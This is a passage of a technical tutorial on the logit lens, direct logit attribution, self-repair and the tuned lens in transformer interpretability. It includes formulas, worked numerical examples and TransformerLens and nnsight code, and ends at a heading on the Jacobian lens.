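# The logit lens in interpretability practice: direct logit attribution, software and uses in alignment

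## What the logit lens does and how it became a routine first step

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result is turned into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the model's output step to the earlier layers as well, so every layer yields a ranked list of possible next words. It requires no training and only a few lines of code. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms people can understand. A writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens on the forum LessWrong in 2020 and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-2.

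### Tokens, layers and logits

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, but GPT-2 splits a rarer word such as "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". At every position in a text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the transformer, the standard design for large language models, by following a single token position. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for the token at that position. In the largest version of GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 entries. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its length is the same at every layer, so a vector from a middle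 layer has the right shape for any operation the model performs at the end.

Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a head can bring information about the chicken to the position of "it". MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are small two-layer networks that process each position separately, with no access to the others. A typical layer contains several heads and one MLP. If h_l stands for the residual stream after layer l, then

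`h_l = h_(l−1) + output of the heads + output of the MLP`

Layer normalization keeps a vector's entries in a manageable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Most current models apply it before the heads read the stream, before the MLP reads it, and once more after the last layer.

The last step turns the vector into a prediction. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalized vector by this matrix gives each token a score, its logit, which is high when the vector points in the direction of that token's column. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. In many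 models, including GPT-2, the unembedding matrix is the input table with its rows and columns swapped.

### Reading an intermediate layer

To use the logit lens, a researcher runs the model once on a text and stores the residual stream after every layer. The researcher then takes the stored vector for one layer and one token position, applies the final layer normalization (LN), multiplies by the unembedding matrix, and sorts the tokens by score:

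`logits at layer l = LN(h_l) · W_U`

`probabilities at layer l = softmax(LN(h_l) · W_U)`

At the last layer these formulas give the model's real output, which makes a convenient check that the code is right.

Because the residual stream is additive, the final vector is the sum of the vector at layer l and everything that later layers add to it. Applying the final normalization and unembedding matrix to the vector at layer l therefore gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. Additivity also allows researchers to divide a prediction among individual heads and MLPs, a method called direct logit attribution.

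Short presentations tend to omit the normalization step. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's pseudo-code, for instance, multiplies the raw vector by the output matrix. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, keep the step because training fits the unembedding matrix to vectors that have already gone through the final normalization. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all logits alike, so omitting that division changes only the model's apparent confidence, but subtracting the mean and applying the learned gain can both reorder the tokens. The original GPT-2 analysis normalized the vector but left out the learned gain and offset. Two implementations may therefore give different top tokens for the same layer of the same model.

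### The findings on GPT-2

In the main demonstration of *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The results appear as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer, and each cell shows the token with the highest logit. Many early predictions are wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the top token in some layers is "enormous" or "massive". After "aut", the top token is "oreceptor" at one stage, and the correct "oregressive" replaces it in later layers. The model's final output can also be wrong. After "model with 175", the top token in the middle layers is "million" and the final prediction is a comma, where the abstract has "billion".

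The top token is only one entry in a distribution over 50,257 tokens, so nostalgebraist added two other displays. One shows where the model's final top token ranked at each earlier layer. In most cases it was already near the top by the middle of the network, even where another token still ranked first.

The other display uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. With P as the model's final distribution and Q as the distribution at an earlier layer, it is

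`KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens v of P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )`

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the earlier layer gives low probability to tokens that are likely in the final output. If the final output puts all its probability on one token, a layer that gives this token 5 percent has a divergence of about 3, and a layer that gives it one chance in a million has a divergence of about 14. By this measure, GPT-2's intermediate distributions moved fairly smoothly toward the final one.

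Across the examples, nostalgebraist describes a common progression in which the earliest layers often give nonsense, the next ones give shallow guesses (such as a word of the right part of speech or register), and later layers give better ones. Some of these phases may be missing for a given token.

The readings almost never looked like the input, even after a single layer, and on the KL plots the distribution jumped at once toward the final output. This was surprising because one might expect a gradual shift from the word just read to the word to come. A commenter named Gurkenglas pointed out a flaw in the reasoning. KL divergence is not symmetric and does not behave like a distance, so a layer can be close to the output without being far from the input. When nostalgebraist measured each layer against the input, the jump was still there but much smaller, and the input token often ranked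 in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,000. The corrected result fits better with Jurafsky and Martin's account, in which the lower layers of the residual stream represent the current token and the highest layers usually represent the next one.

A logit lens reading can leave out information the model has. In one example, the prompt began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", and its second sentence opened with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 predicted the obvious continuation, "plasma", but the word ranked poorly through most of the network and reached the top only in the very last layers. Information about the word must have been somewhere in the model all along for the model to copy it. Nostalgebraist found that the word was unusually well preserved through the later layers at the position where it first occurs. A plausible explanation is that the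 model stores the word there and fetches it late, though nostalgebraist offers this as a guess and notes that other rare tokens did not show the same pattern.

Nostalgebraist calls the method a "lens" because it is one way of extracting information from the model's activations, which probably also contain information that nobody could recognize as scores over tokens. Nostalgebraist writes that it shows "some of what is going on".

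### Why a middle layer is readable at all

GPT-2's training scores only the final output, so it doesn't require the middle layers to be readable. A model could in principle make exactly the same predictions while rotating the vector arbitrarily at each layer and compensating for the rotation in the next. No information would be lost, but the unembedding matrix would produce gibberish everywhere except at the end.

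According to nostalgebraist, two features of ordinary transformers work against this, so predictions tend to develop gradually. The main one is the residual connection. Each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the easiest thing for a layer to do is leave the vector mostly unchanged, and a direction that represents a given token at the top of the model tends to mean something similar lower down. The other is weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the model's weights, which favours many small changes over one large change. If ten layers each contribute a tenth of an adjustment, the sum of the squares is a tenth of what it would be if one layer made the whole adjustment.

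Evidence from before nostalgebraist's post already suggested that these tendencies do not guarantee a readable middle layer. In January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, tried essentially the same technique on BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to restore hidden words in a sentence. They fed each layer's vectors straight into BERT's pretrained output layer, with no further training, and checked how many of the input tokens this recovered. For most of the models they tested, the intermediate layers recovered more than 80 percent. Layers 8 and 9 of the 12-layer BERT-base recovered the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" in full, and most other layers made only small errors.

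BERT-large was the exception. Its accuracy was far lower than BERT-base's, especially in the early layers, even though the two models have the same residual connections and normalization. Kao and colleagues concluded that these structures alone could not explain the effect, and they left the cause open. Later work on GPT-type models supports their caution. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Furman and colleagues could not get plausible predictions from BLOOM or GPT-Neo with the plain logit lens. Both the tuned lens and the more recent Jacobian lens add a correction for each layer.

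A commenter on nostalgebraist's post later pointed out that the method had appeared earlier in the BERT paper and asked readers to cite both the paper and the post. Kao and colleagues recovered BERT's input sentence, whereas the GPT-2 readings were predictions of the next token. Much of this difference follows from the models' tasks, since BERT's output layer predicts the token at its own position and GPT-2's predicts the one after it.

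### From forum post to standard method

The method spread quickly. By May 2021 nostalgebraist had published a second notebook that applied it to models with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's November 2025 survey includes pseudo-code for the logit lens and lists methods derived from it, including versions for translation-style models with a separate encoder and for image generators.

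The logit lens is now taught as a basic tool. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, introduces it before circuit analysis, interventions or any other technique for studying a model's internals. According to the textbook, the lens is highly informative in roughly the final third of a network but often yields gibberish in the early layers, which may hold information that the unembedding matrix does not pick up, such as a token's position.

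In *Neural Mechanics*, Bau (2026) taught the logit lens in the first week of a Northeastern University course in January 2026, under the heading "First interpretability method". Students gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" and read the resulting grid. The lens shows some weight on "Miles" from layer 23 to layer 29, "horn" leads at layer 30, and "trumpet" leads only at the final layer, 31. The course web page, *Week 1* (Northeastern University), illustrates the same prompt with a neater sequence that runs from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet". In the actual grid, most of the leading candidates appear suddenly at the end, and beginners should expect real results to look more like that. The page also includes an exercise in which students design follow-up experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations of what they see.

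Research papers often use the logit lens to study some other question. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used it to study at what depth a model settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They sampled 100 questions from each of four question sets and recorded the logits of the answer letters at every layer of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed near 25 percent, the rate of random guessing among four options, until a particular layer and then rose sharply. The Qwen model's accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 26 to 87 percent at layer 25, and its final output scored 86 percent.

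The paper calls this the "hard decision layer" and describes it as fixed for each model, although Llama's jump comes at layer 18 on three of the question sets and at layer 23 on the fourth. The measurement also has the same limits as the lens. Chance-level accuracy before layer 25 means that the answer cannot be decoded there with the unembedding matrix, but Qwen may already represent it in another form, as GPT-2 evidently did with "plasma".

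## Direct logit attribution: dividing a prediction among the parts of a model

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component's output raises or lowers the final logit of a chosen token. A logit lens reading at a middle layer does not show which heads and MLPs produced it.

The method grew out of work at the AI company Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed very small transformers that had attention heads but no MLPs. In their related-work section, they credited the logit lens with using the same linear structure, but they decided that the residual stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". They instead multiplied out the weights to see how each component that writes to the residual stream connects to the logits.

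### From a sum of outputs to a sum of contributions

After the last layer, the vector at a token position is

`h_final = embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs`

An attention layer is usually described as stacking its heads' results into one long vector and multiplying that vector by a single matrix, which obscures each head's separate output. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into one block per head and show that the layer's output is the sum of the blocks' outputs. An MLP's output is likewise a sum over its neurons, so a prediction can be attributed to single neurons.

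Multiplying a sum by the unembedding matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term separately and adding the products. The final layer normalization comes first, however, and part of it is not linear. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned gain are the same linear operations for every vector, so researchers can fold them into the unembedding matrix in advance. The learned offset adds a fixed amount to each logit whatever the text. That leaves the division by the standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector. Attribution takes this number, the scale s, from the actual run and divides every component's output by it. If d is the (folded) unembedding column of the right token minus that of the wrong token, then

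`contribution of a component = (its output · d) / s`

`logit difference = sum of all contributions + a constant from the offset`

The split is exact for the run being analyzed, but it does not show what s would have been if one of the components had produced a different output.

Researchers usually attribute the difference between two tokens' logits, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If a component raises every logit by 3, taking the difference cancels that shift. The choice of wrong token also determines which other effects cancel. With "Mary" as the right answer and "John" as the wrong one, a head that raises the logits of all names equally scores zero.

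Elhage and colleagues give a formula for the "logit effect" of a single head h on the next token:

`logit effect = entry for the next token in (W_U · W_O^h · r^h)`

Here r^h is the mixture of information that the head gathers at the current token from the positions it attends to, and W_O^h is the head's output matrix. The formula leaves out normalization and appears in a caption about an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The name "direct logit attribution" came into use later. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) already describe the technique as common, although other researchers at the time still wrote of "projection" or "unembedding".

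### A worked example

In a simple example, the residual stream has only two entries and the direction d is (1, 1). The normalisation has no mean-centring, gain or offset, so the scale is the square root of the average squared entry. The embedding, two heads in successive layers and an MLP add to the stream in turn. The final vector is (2, 2), which has a scale of 2.

| Component | Writes | Contribution | Contributions so far | Logit lens reading |
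|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Head A | (4, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.71 |
| Head B | (−2, 0) | −1 | 1.5 | 1.90 |
| MLP | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The contributions add up to the model's actual logit difference of 2, but before the last row the running total differs from the logit lens result. After head A, the stream is (4, 1), and its dot product with d is 5. Attribution divides 5 by the final scale of 2 and gets 2.5. The logit lens divides by the stream's scale at that point, about 2.92, and gets 1.71.

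The lens reading and the running total can even move in opposite directions. Head B contributes −1 to the right token, yet the lens reading rises from 1.71 to 1.90 because the head reduces the dot product by 40 percent, from 5 to 3, and the scale by 46 percent, from 2.92 to 1.58. A rise in the logit lens between two layers is therefore weak evidence that the components in between wrote in favour of the token. If a researcher applies the final scale at every layer, the readings match the running totals.

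### Finding the heads that supply a name

The best-known use of these ideas on a full language model is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. They built the sentences from 15 templates, filled with random single-token names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

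To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a causal test of one route through the model. They ran GPT-2 on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence with one head's output taken from the copy, held all other heads at their original outputs, and measured the change in the logit difference. Replacing the output of any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop, so these heads normally favor the right name. Two others, in layers 10 and 11, caused a large rise, so they normally reduce the right name's advantage. Later MLPs could still respond to the swap, so the direct effect measured by path patching includes routes through those MLPs, which direct logit attribution excludes.

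Path patching showed that these heads affect the answer, and projection helped explain what they write. Wang and colleagues took the dot product of each supporting head's output with the unembedding vectors of the two names. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. These dot products omit the final normalization scale, but according to a footnote, more complicated approximations that included it gave similar results.

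Wang and colleagues also computed a copy score to check whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, applied the weights that determine what the head would write if it attended only to that position, and passed the result through the final normalization and unembedding matrix. For each of the three supporting heads, which they called name mover heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The two opposing heads, called negative name mover heads, scored 98 percent with the sign of their output reversed, compared with 12 percent for an average head. They lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which may help the model avoid confident mistakes.

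Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though removing these heads should have ruined the model's performance. When they repeated the path patching, they found that other heads had taken over, and labelled eight of them "backup name movers". One of the negative name movers had even begun to support the right name. The backups have only slight effects in the intact model, so direct logit attribution on an ordinary run would rank them low.

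### When a later component erases an earlier one

Attribution measures what a component writes and does not include how later components respond to it. Suppose that head B in the worked example always writes the negative of half of head A's output. If a researcher removes A, B writes nothing either, and the stream ends at (0, 2). With the scale held at 2, the logit difference falls from 2 to 1. The drop is only 1, although A's attribution is 2, because removing A also removes B's entry of −1. The total attribution is still correct, but A's entry is misleading on its own.

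Elhage and colleagues suspected that real models do something like this. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so space in the stream is scarce, and they saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. Janiak and colleagues found a clear case in a four-layer model. On 300 random samples of the training data, they measured how much of each component's output remained in the stream at later points. The output of one head in the first layer remained almost intact through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of it.

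Janiak and colleagues tested whether the later heads were responding to the earlier one. They subtracted the early head's output from the information that the six later heads could copy, but left it in the stream. After the third layer's heads had written to the stream, 91 percent of the output remained, compared with 12 percent in the normal run. The erasure therefore depended mostly on the six heads reading the early head's output.

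Across the model's top two predictions in 30 text samples, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61 percent of the early head's apparent contribution. Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts designed to make the method mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model predicts "bottom" and attribution credits the early head with much of the preference for "bottom" over "top". When they fed that head unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed, so its apparent preference for "bottom" depended little on the prompt. The same replacement sharply changed the scores of the heads with the highest attribution on each prompt, as expected if those heads use the text.

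This is one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the prompts to expose it. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which tends to cancel constant preferences of this kind. They also recommend a causal test.

More recent evidence suggests that partial erasure is common in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of successive layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers is about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. When the researchers scaled up one layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly, so the opposition is at least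 partly a response to the earlier layer.

Researchers worked out much of the standard practice on GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern. The finding does not directly imply errors in attribution, because Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors and did not measure the part that points toward particular tokens. The opposition is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where components usually have little direct effect on the logits.

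### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

A component's direct effect is the change in the output when its own contribution changes and everything else stays the same. Its total effect also includes the responses of all later components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show that attribution with a fixed scale measures the direct effect, while ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Only components at the token position of the prediction can have a direct effect. A head that gathers essential information at an earlier position scores zero, because another head must carry its output to the position of the prediction.

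McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer's heads or MLP at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this ablation changed the top token's logit by less than the attribution score. One would expect a larger change, since ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it. In one example, when they disabled the heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

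Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect.

Two small circuits show why a component with a large attribution score but a small ablation effect is hard to interpret. In the erasure circuit, a later component always cancels the first one, so the first never affects the output. In the self-repair circuit, the first component supplies the output, and a backup acts only if the first fails. Deleting the first component leaves the output unchanged in both circuits. Attribution overstates its importance in the erasure circuit, and ablation understates it in the self-repair circuit. To tell the two apart, a researcher can repeat the attribution after the ablation. A later component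 whose large negative score has shrunk was erasing the first, and a component that has gained a large positive score is a backup.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to ordinary text and single heads. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They ablated every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Occasionally the model did better without the head.

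Rushing and Nanda found that the normalization scale caused some self-repair even when no head or MLP came after the one they removed. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. In the worked example, the stream without head A ends at (0, 2), where the scale is about 1.41, so the logit difference is 1.41 instead of the 1 calculated at fixed scale. Removing A subtracts its 2, but B then has nothing to erase, which adds back 1, and the smaller scale adds back another 0.41, for a net loss of 0.59.

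When a head is ablated, normalization makes up for around 30 percent of its direct effect on average, by Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate. Replacing the head's output with zeros changes the normalization scale most. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head mattered most, the scale shrank every time its output was replaced with zeros, and 91 percent of the time when it was replaced with output from other text. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros or holding the scale fixed during ablation.

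### Combining attribution with interventions

Recent studies often combine attribution with causal tests because the two measure different things. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines 50 small transformers that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how plentiful its rational solutions are, from numbers associated with different primes. Attribution shows that the MLP in the last layer contributes most of the answer, on average 7.5 times as much as a single head. Attribution can't show which primes the answer depends on, so the study also uses activation patching, which copies an internal state from a run on one curve into a run on another. The primes that mattered most in this test were not the ones that the model attended to most.

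Patching is sometimes less suitable than attribution. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that resolve the conflict in prompts whose worked examples contradict each other. Patching in a state from a prompt without contradictions removes the conflict before those heads can act on it, so heads that merely detect the conflict appear to resolve it. The study therefore uses attribution, which measures each head's direct contribution on the evidence that the head actually received. This is a good reason to prefer attribution for finding where the answer is written, although erasure can still distort the scores.

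Most studies use attribution to choose candidates for further testing, because a single run scores every component. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their projection onto the logit difference and states that these scores need not add up to the true effect of an intervention. It then tests the top heads as a group, first by setting their outputs to zero and then by replacing those outputs with averages from the opposite condition.

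The ranking seems to work better in some cases than in others. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) compares heads chosen by projection alone with heads chosen by a score that also includes the size of their contribution. It ablates the top six heads of each kind and measures the loss in F1, a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1. A larger loss means the method found more influential heads. For heads tied to correct positive answers, the loss was 0.009 with projection alone and 0.014 with the other score. For heads tied to correct negative answers, projection alone did better, with a loss of 0.015 against 0.009. All the losses are small, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either method.

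Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, used attribution at a much finer scale, scoring every MLP neuron and every channel of every head in 18 models. The contributions cancel heavily, and those that push against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net result. If the signs are ignored, most of the total for one prediction comes from between 3,000 and 200,000 components. Measured against the net result, 53 components account for 90 percent of a prediction in Oskin's main model, which has the design of GPT-2 small.

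Part of that reduction is arithmetic. When the opposing contributions are seven times the net, the supporting ones are eight times the net, so about a ninth of the support is enough to reach 90 percent of the net. Oskin's interventions are stronger evidence that the high-scoring components matter. At the position of the prediction, Oskin kept only eight components, set the others to zero and let the eight recompute. The model still produced the same token, whereas eight random components failed on all 115 predictions tested. In twelve models from other developers, between two and sixteen components were enough. All components still ran normally at earlier positions, so the few that were kept complete a prediction from information that many others have already computed.

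## Running the analysis: software and the choice of lens

The logit lens and direct logit attribution both start from a record of a model's internal vectors during one run. Two open-source Python libraries, TransformerLens and nnsight, collect that record. TransformerLens has built-in functions for both analyses, while nnsight users access the parts of the original model and write the calculations themselves.

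### The steps in TransformerLens

The function `run_with_cache` runs the model on a prompt and returns the final logits together with a cache of its internal activations. This code applies both methods to GPT-2 small's prediction of "Mary":

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
prompt = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
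logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

# Logit lens at the last token position
stream, layers = cache.accumulated_resid(apply_ln=True, return_labels=True)
lens_logits = stream[:, 0, -1] @ model.W_U + model.b_U

# Direct logit attribution for " Mary" minus " John"
parts, names = cache.decompose_resid(return_labels=True)
scores = cache.logit_attrs(parts, " Mary", " John")[:, 0, -1]
```

For the lens, `accumulated_resid` returns the residual stream before each layer and after the last one. With `apply_ln=True` it also applies the final normalization, computing a new mean and scale for each layer's vector. The `layer` option, which stops the stack early, is best left unset. Setting it makes the code divide by the scale from that layer's own input normalization, so the result is no longer a logit lens reading.

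The library's annotated source code, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), includes an example with a tiny eight-layer model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". With ranks counted from zero, the token " road" has rank 4,442 before the first layer, 78 before the seventh, 387 before the eighth and 6 at the end. The token includes the space before "road", and without it the code would look up a different token.

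For attribution, `decompose_resid` returns the embeddings and the output of every attention layer and MLP. `stack_head_results` splits the attention outputs by head. `logit_attrs` then computes each output's contribution to the logit difference. It already divides by the final scale, so `apply_ln` should stay off in the earlier step to avoid normalizing the outputs twice.

According to the TransformerLens documentation, keeping track of indexes is the biggest source of bugs, and the library's own attribution example contains one. The example scores ten components at seven token positions, finds the largest of the 70 values, and uses that value's place in the flattened list to look up a component's name. It prints the name of layer 3's attention output, but the value belongs to the token embedding at the sixth position. Selecting the last position before looking for the largest value, as the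 code above does with `[:, 0, -1]`, avoids the mistake.

Scoring every neuron takes far more memory because the library first builds a full residual-stream vector for each one. The option `project_output_onto` multiplies the neurons' output weights by the chosen token direction beforehand, so the code stores only one number per neuron.

### Folding, biases and the sum check

Folding moves the final normalization's gain into the unembedding matrix and its offset into `b_U`, the unembedding bias. `logit_attrs` does not multiply by the gain, so its scores are wrong unless the gain is already in the matrix.

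Version 3 of the library made this easier to get wrong. The older loader, `HookedTransformer`, reimplements each model and folds weights by default. The new one, `TransformerBridge`, wraps the original implementation from Hugging Face (the main public repository of open models) and leaves the weights unchanged. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, users whose attribution code relies on folded weights should call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. By default, that call also centres the unembedding matrix, which shifts every logit by the same amount, so a single logit may no longer match the one from Hugging Face.

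The guide recommends the bridge for new work, but the notes on the cache still warn that the cache works only with `HookedTransformer`, although parts of the code support both. For attribution, the older loader, `HookedTransformer`, is the safer choice when both loaders cover the model.

Biases need a decision too. The library treats a logit lens with or without `b_U` as valid. Including it makes the last row equal the model's real output. `logit_attrs` leaves it out, so the researcher has to add it before comparing the total with the real logit difference:

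```python
mary, john = model.to_single_token(" Mary"), model.to_single_token(" John")
real = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]
total = scores.sum() + model.b_U[mary] - model.b_U[john]
```

The two numbers should agree up to rounding error. A gap usually means unfolded weights, a second normalization, the wrong token position or a missing component. Head scores alone will fail this check because they omit the embeddings, the MLPs and the attention layers' output biases. Setting `incl_remainder=True` in `stack_head_results` adds all of these as one extra entry. The check covers only the arithmetic, and a correct total can still include a large score for a head whose output later heads erase, as Janiak and colleagues found.

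A single function may eventually replace these steps. In May 2026, *Add Direct Logit Attribution tool for TransformerBridge* (TravisHaa, 2026) proposed one that returns each component's or layer's contribution to a logit difference. The proposal was still awaiting a decision that month. The official source code of June 9 still directs users to `decompose_resid` and `logit_attrs`, and the migration guide mentions no dedicated tool.

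### The same analysis in nnsight

With nnsight, the logit lens is a short recipe that uses the model's own modules. Code inside a `trace` block runs as part of the model's computation, and `.save()` keeps a value after the block ends:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2", device_map="auto")
with model.trace(prompt):
    h = model.transformer.h[8].output[0]
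    lens_logits = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h)).save()
```

Here `h[8]` is the ninth layer, `ln_f` the final normalization and `lm_head` the unembedding step. The recipe calls the original modules, so it includes the gain and offset without folding. The names vary between model families. Llama's layers, for example, are under `model.model.layers`. Some versions of the Hugging Face code return a layer's output as a tuple and others as a plain array, so it is worth checking the shape of `h` before trusting a reading.

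Attribution takes more work because the user has to save every attention and MLP output and code the formula by hand, including the normalization gain and, for single heads, the split of each attention layer into heads.

The main advantage of nnsight is that it can run very large models remotely. Adding `remote=True` to the `trace` call sends the computation to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that hosts large open models on shared servers. A researcher with a laptop can then study a model that would otherwise need several GPUs, provided that NDIF hosts it. nnsight can also wrap almost any PyTorch model, so it suits unusual designs. TransformerLens 3 supports more than 50 architectures, but its developers were still working out how the bridge should load a model across several GPUs when they wrote the migration guide. TransformerLens is quicker and less error-prone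 for attribution on a small or medium-sized model.

### The tuned lens

Both libraries will produce a logit lens reading for any supported model, but the reading may be poor. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

They give two reasons for such failures. First, the later layers, which the logit lens skips, may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and leaving it out gives the unembedding matrix an input unlike any it normally receives. Second, the way the model represents information drifts from layer to layer, and a few entries of the residual stream can be very large in some layers but not in others.

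Even plausible logit lens readings can be biased toward certain tokens. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each layer's predicted distribution over many texts and compared it with the average final distribution. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability in both. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the divergence between the average outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models is only 0.0068 bits. A token may therefore rank high at a middle layer on almost any text, so a researcher should check readings on unrelated prompts before interpreting a high rank.

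The tuned lens corrects each layer with a trained matrix A_l and a trained constant vector b_l:

`tuned lens at layer l = softmax(LN(A_l · h_l + b_l) · W_U)`

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize the average of

`KL(final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution at layer l)`

The model's weights stay fixed during training. A_l starts as the identity matrix, and training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of corrections in under an hour on eight A40 GPUs, and they released trained corrections for common models.

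On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On ordinary text, its predictions diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on chat data there was no significant difference. Researchers can therefore often use one lens to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

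The tuned lens is well suited to measuring when a prediction settles. Belrose and colleagues counted the layers before Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and compared this count with how late in training the model learned the answer. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

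The Tuned Lens documentation loads GPT-2 into TransformerLens with folding turned off, because the tuned lens applies the final normalization itself. Attribution scores require folding, so the simplest way to use both methods is to load the model twice.

A more basic objection is that a tuned lens is trained to make an early layer's reading match the model's final answer, even if the model has only reached an intermediate step at that layer. If the model answers a question with "red" after first identifying Mars, the lens may show "red" long before the model has computed it. The lens then predicts the output better but can hide the step through Mars from a researcher who wants to see it.

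### The Jacobian lens

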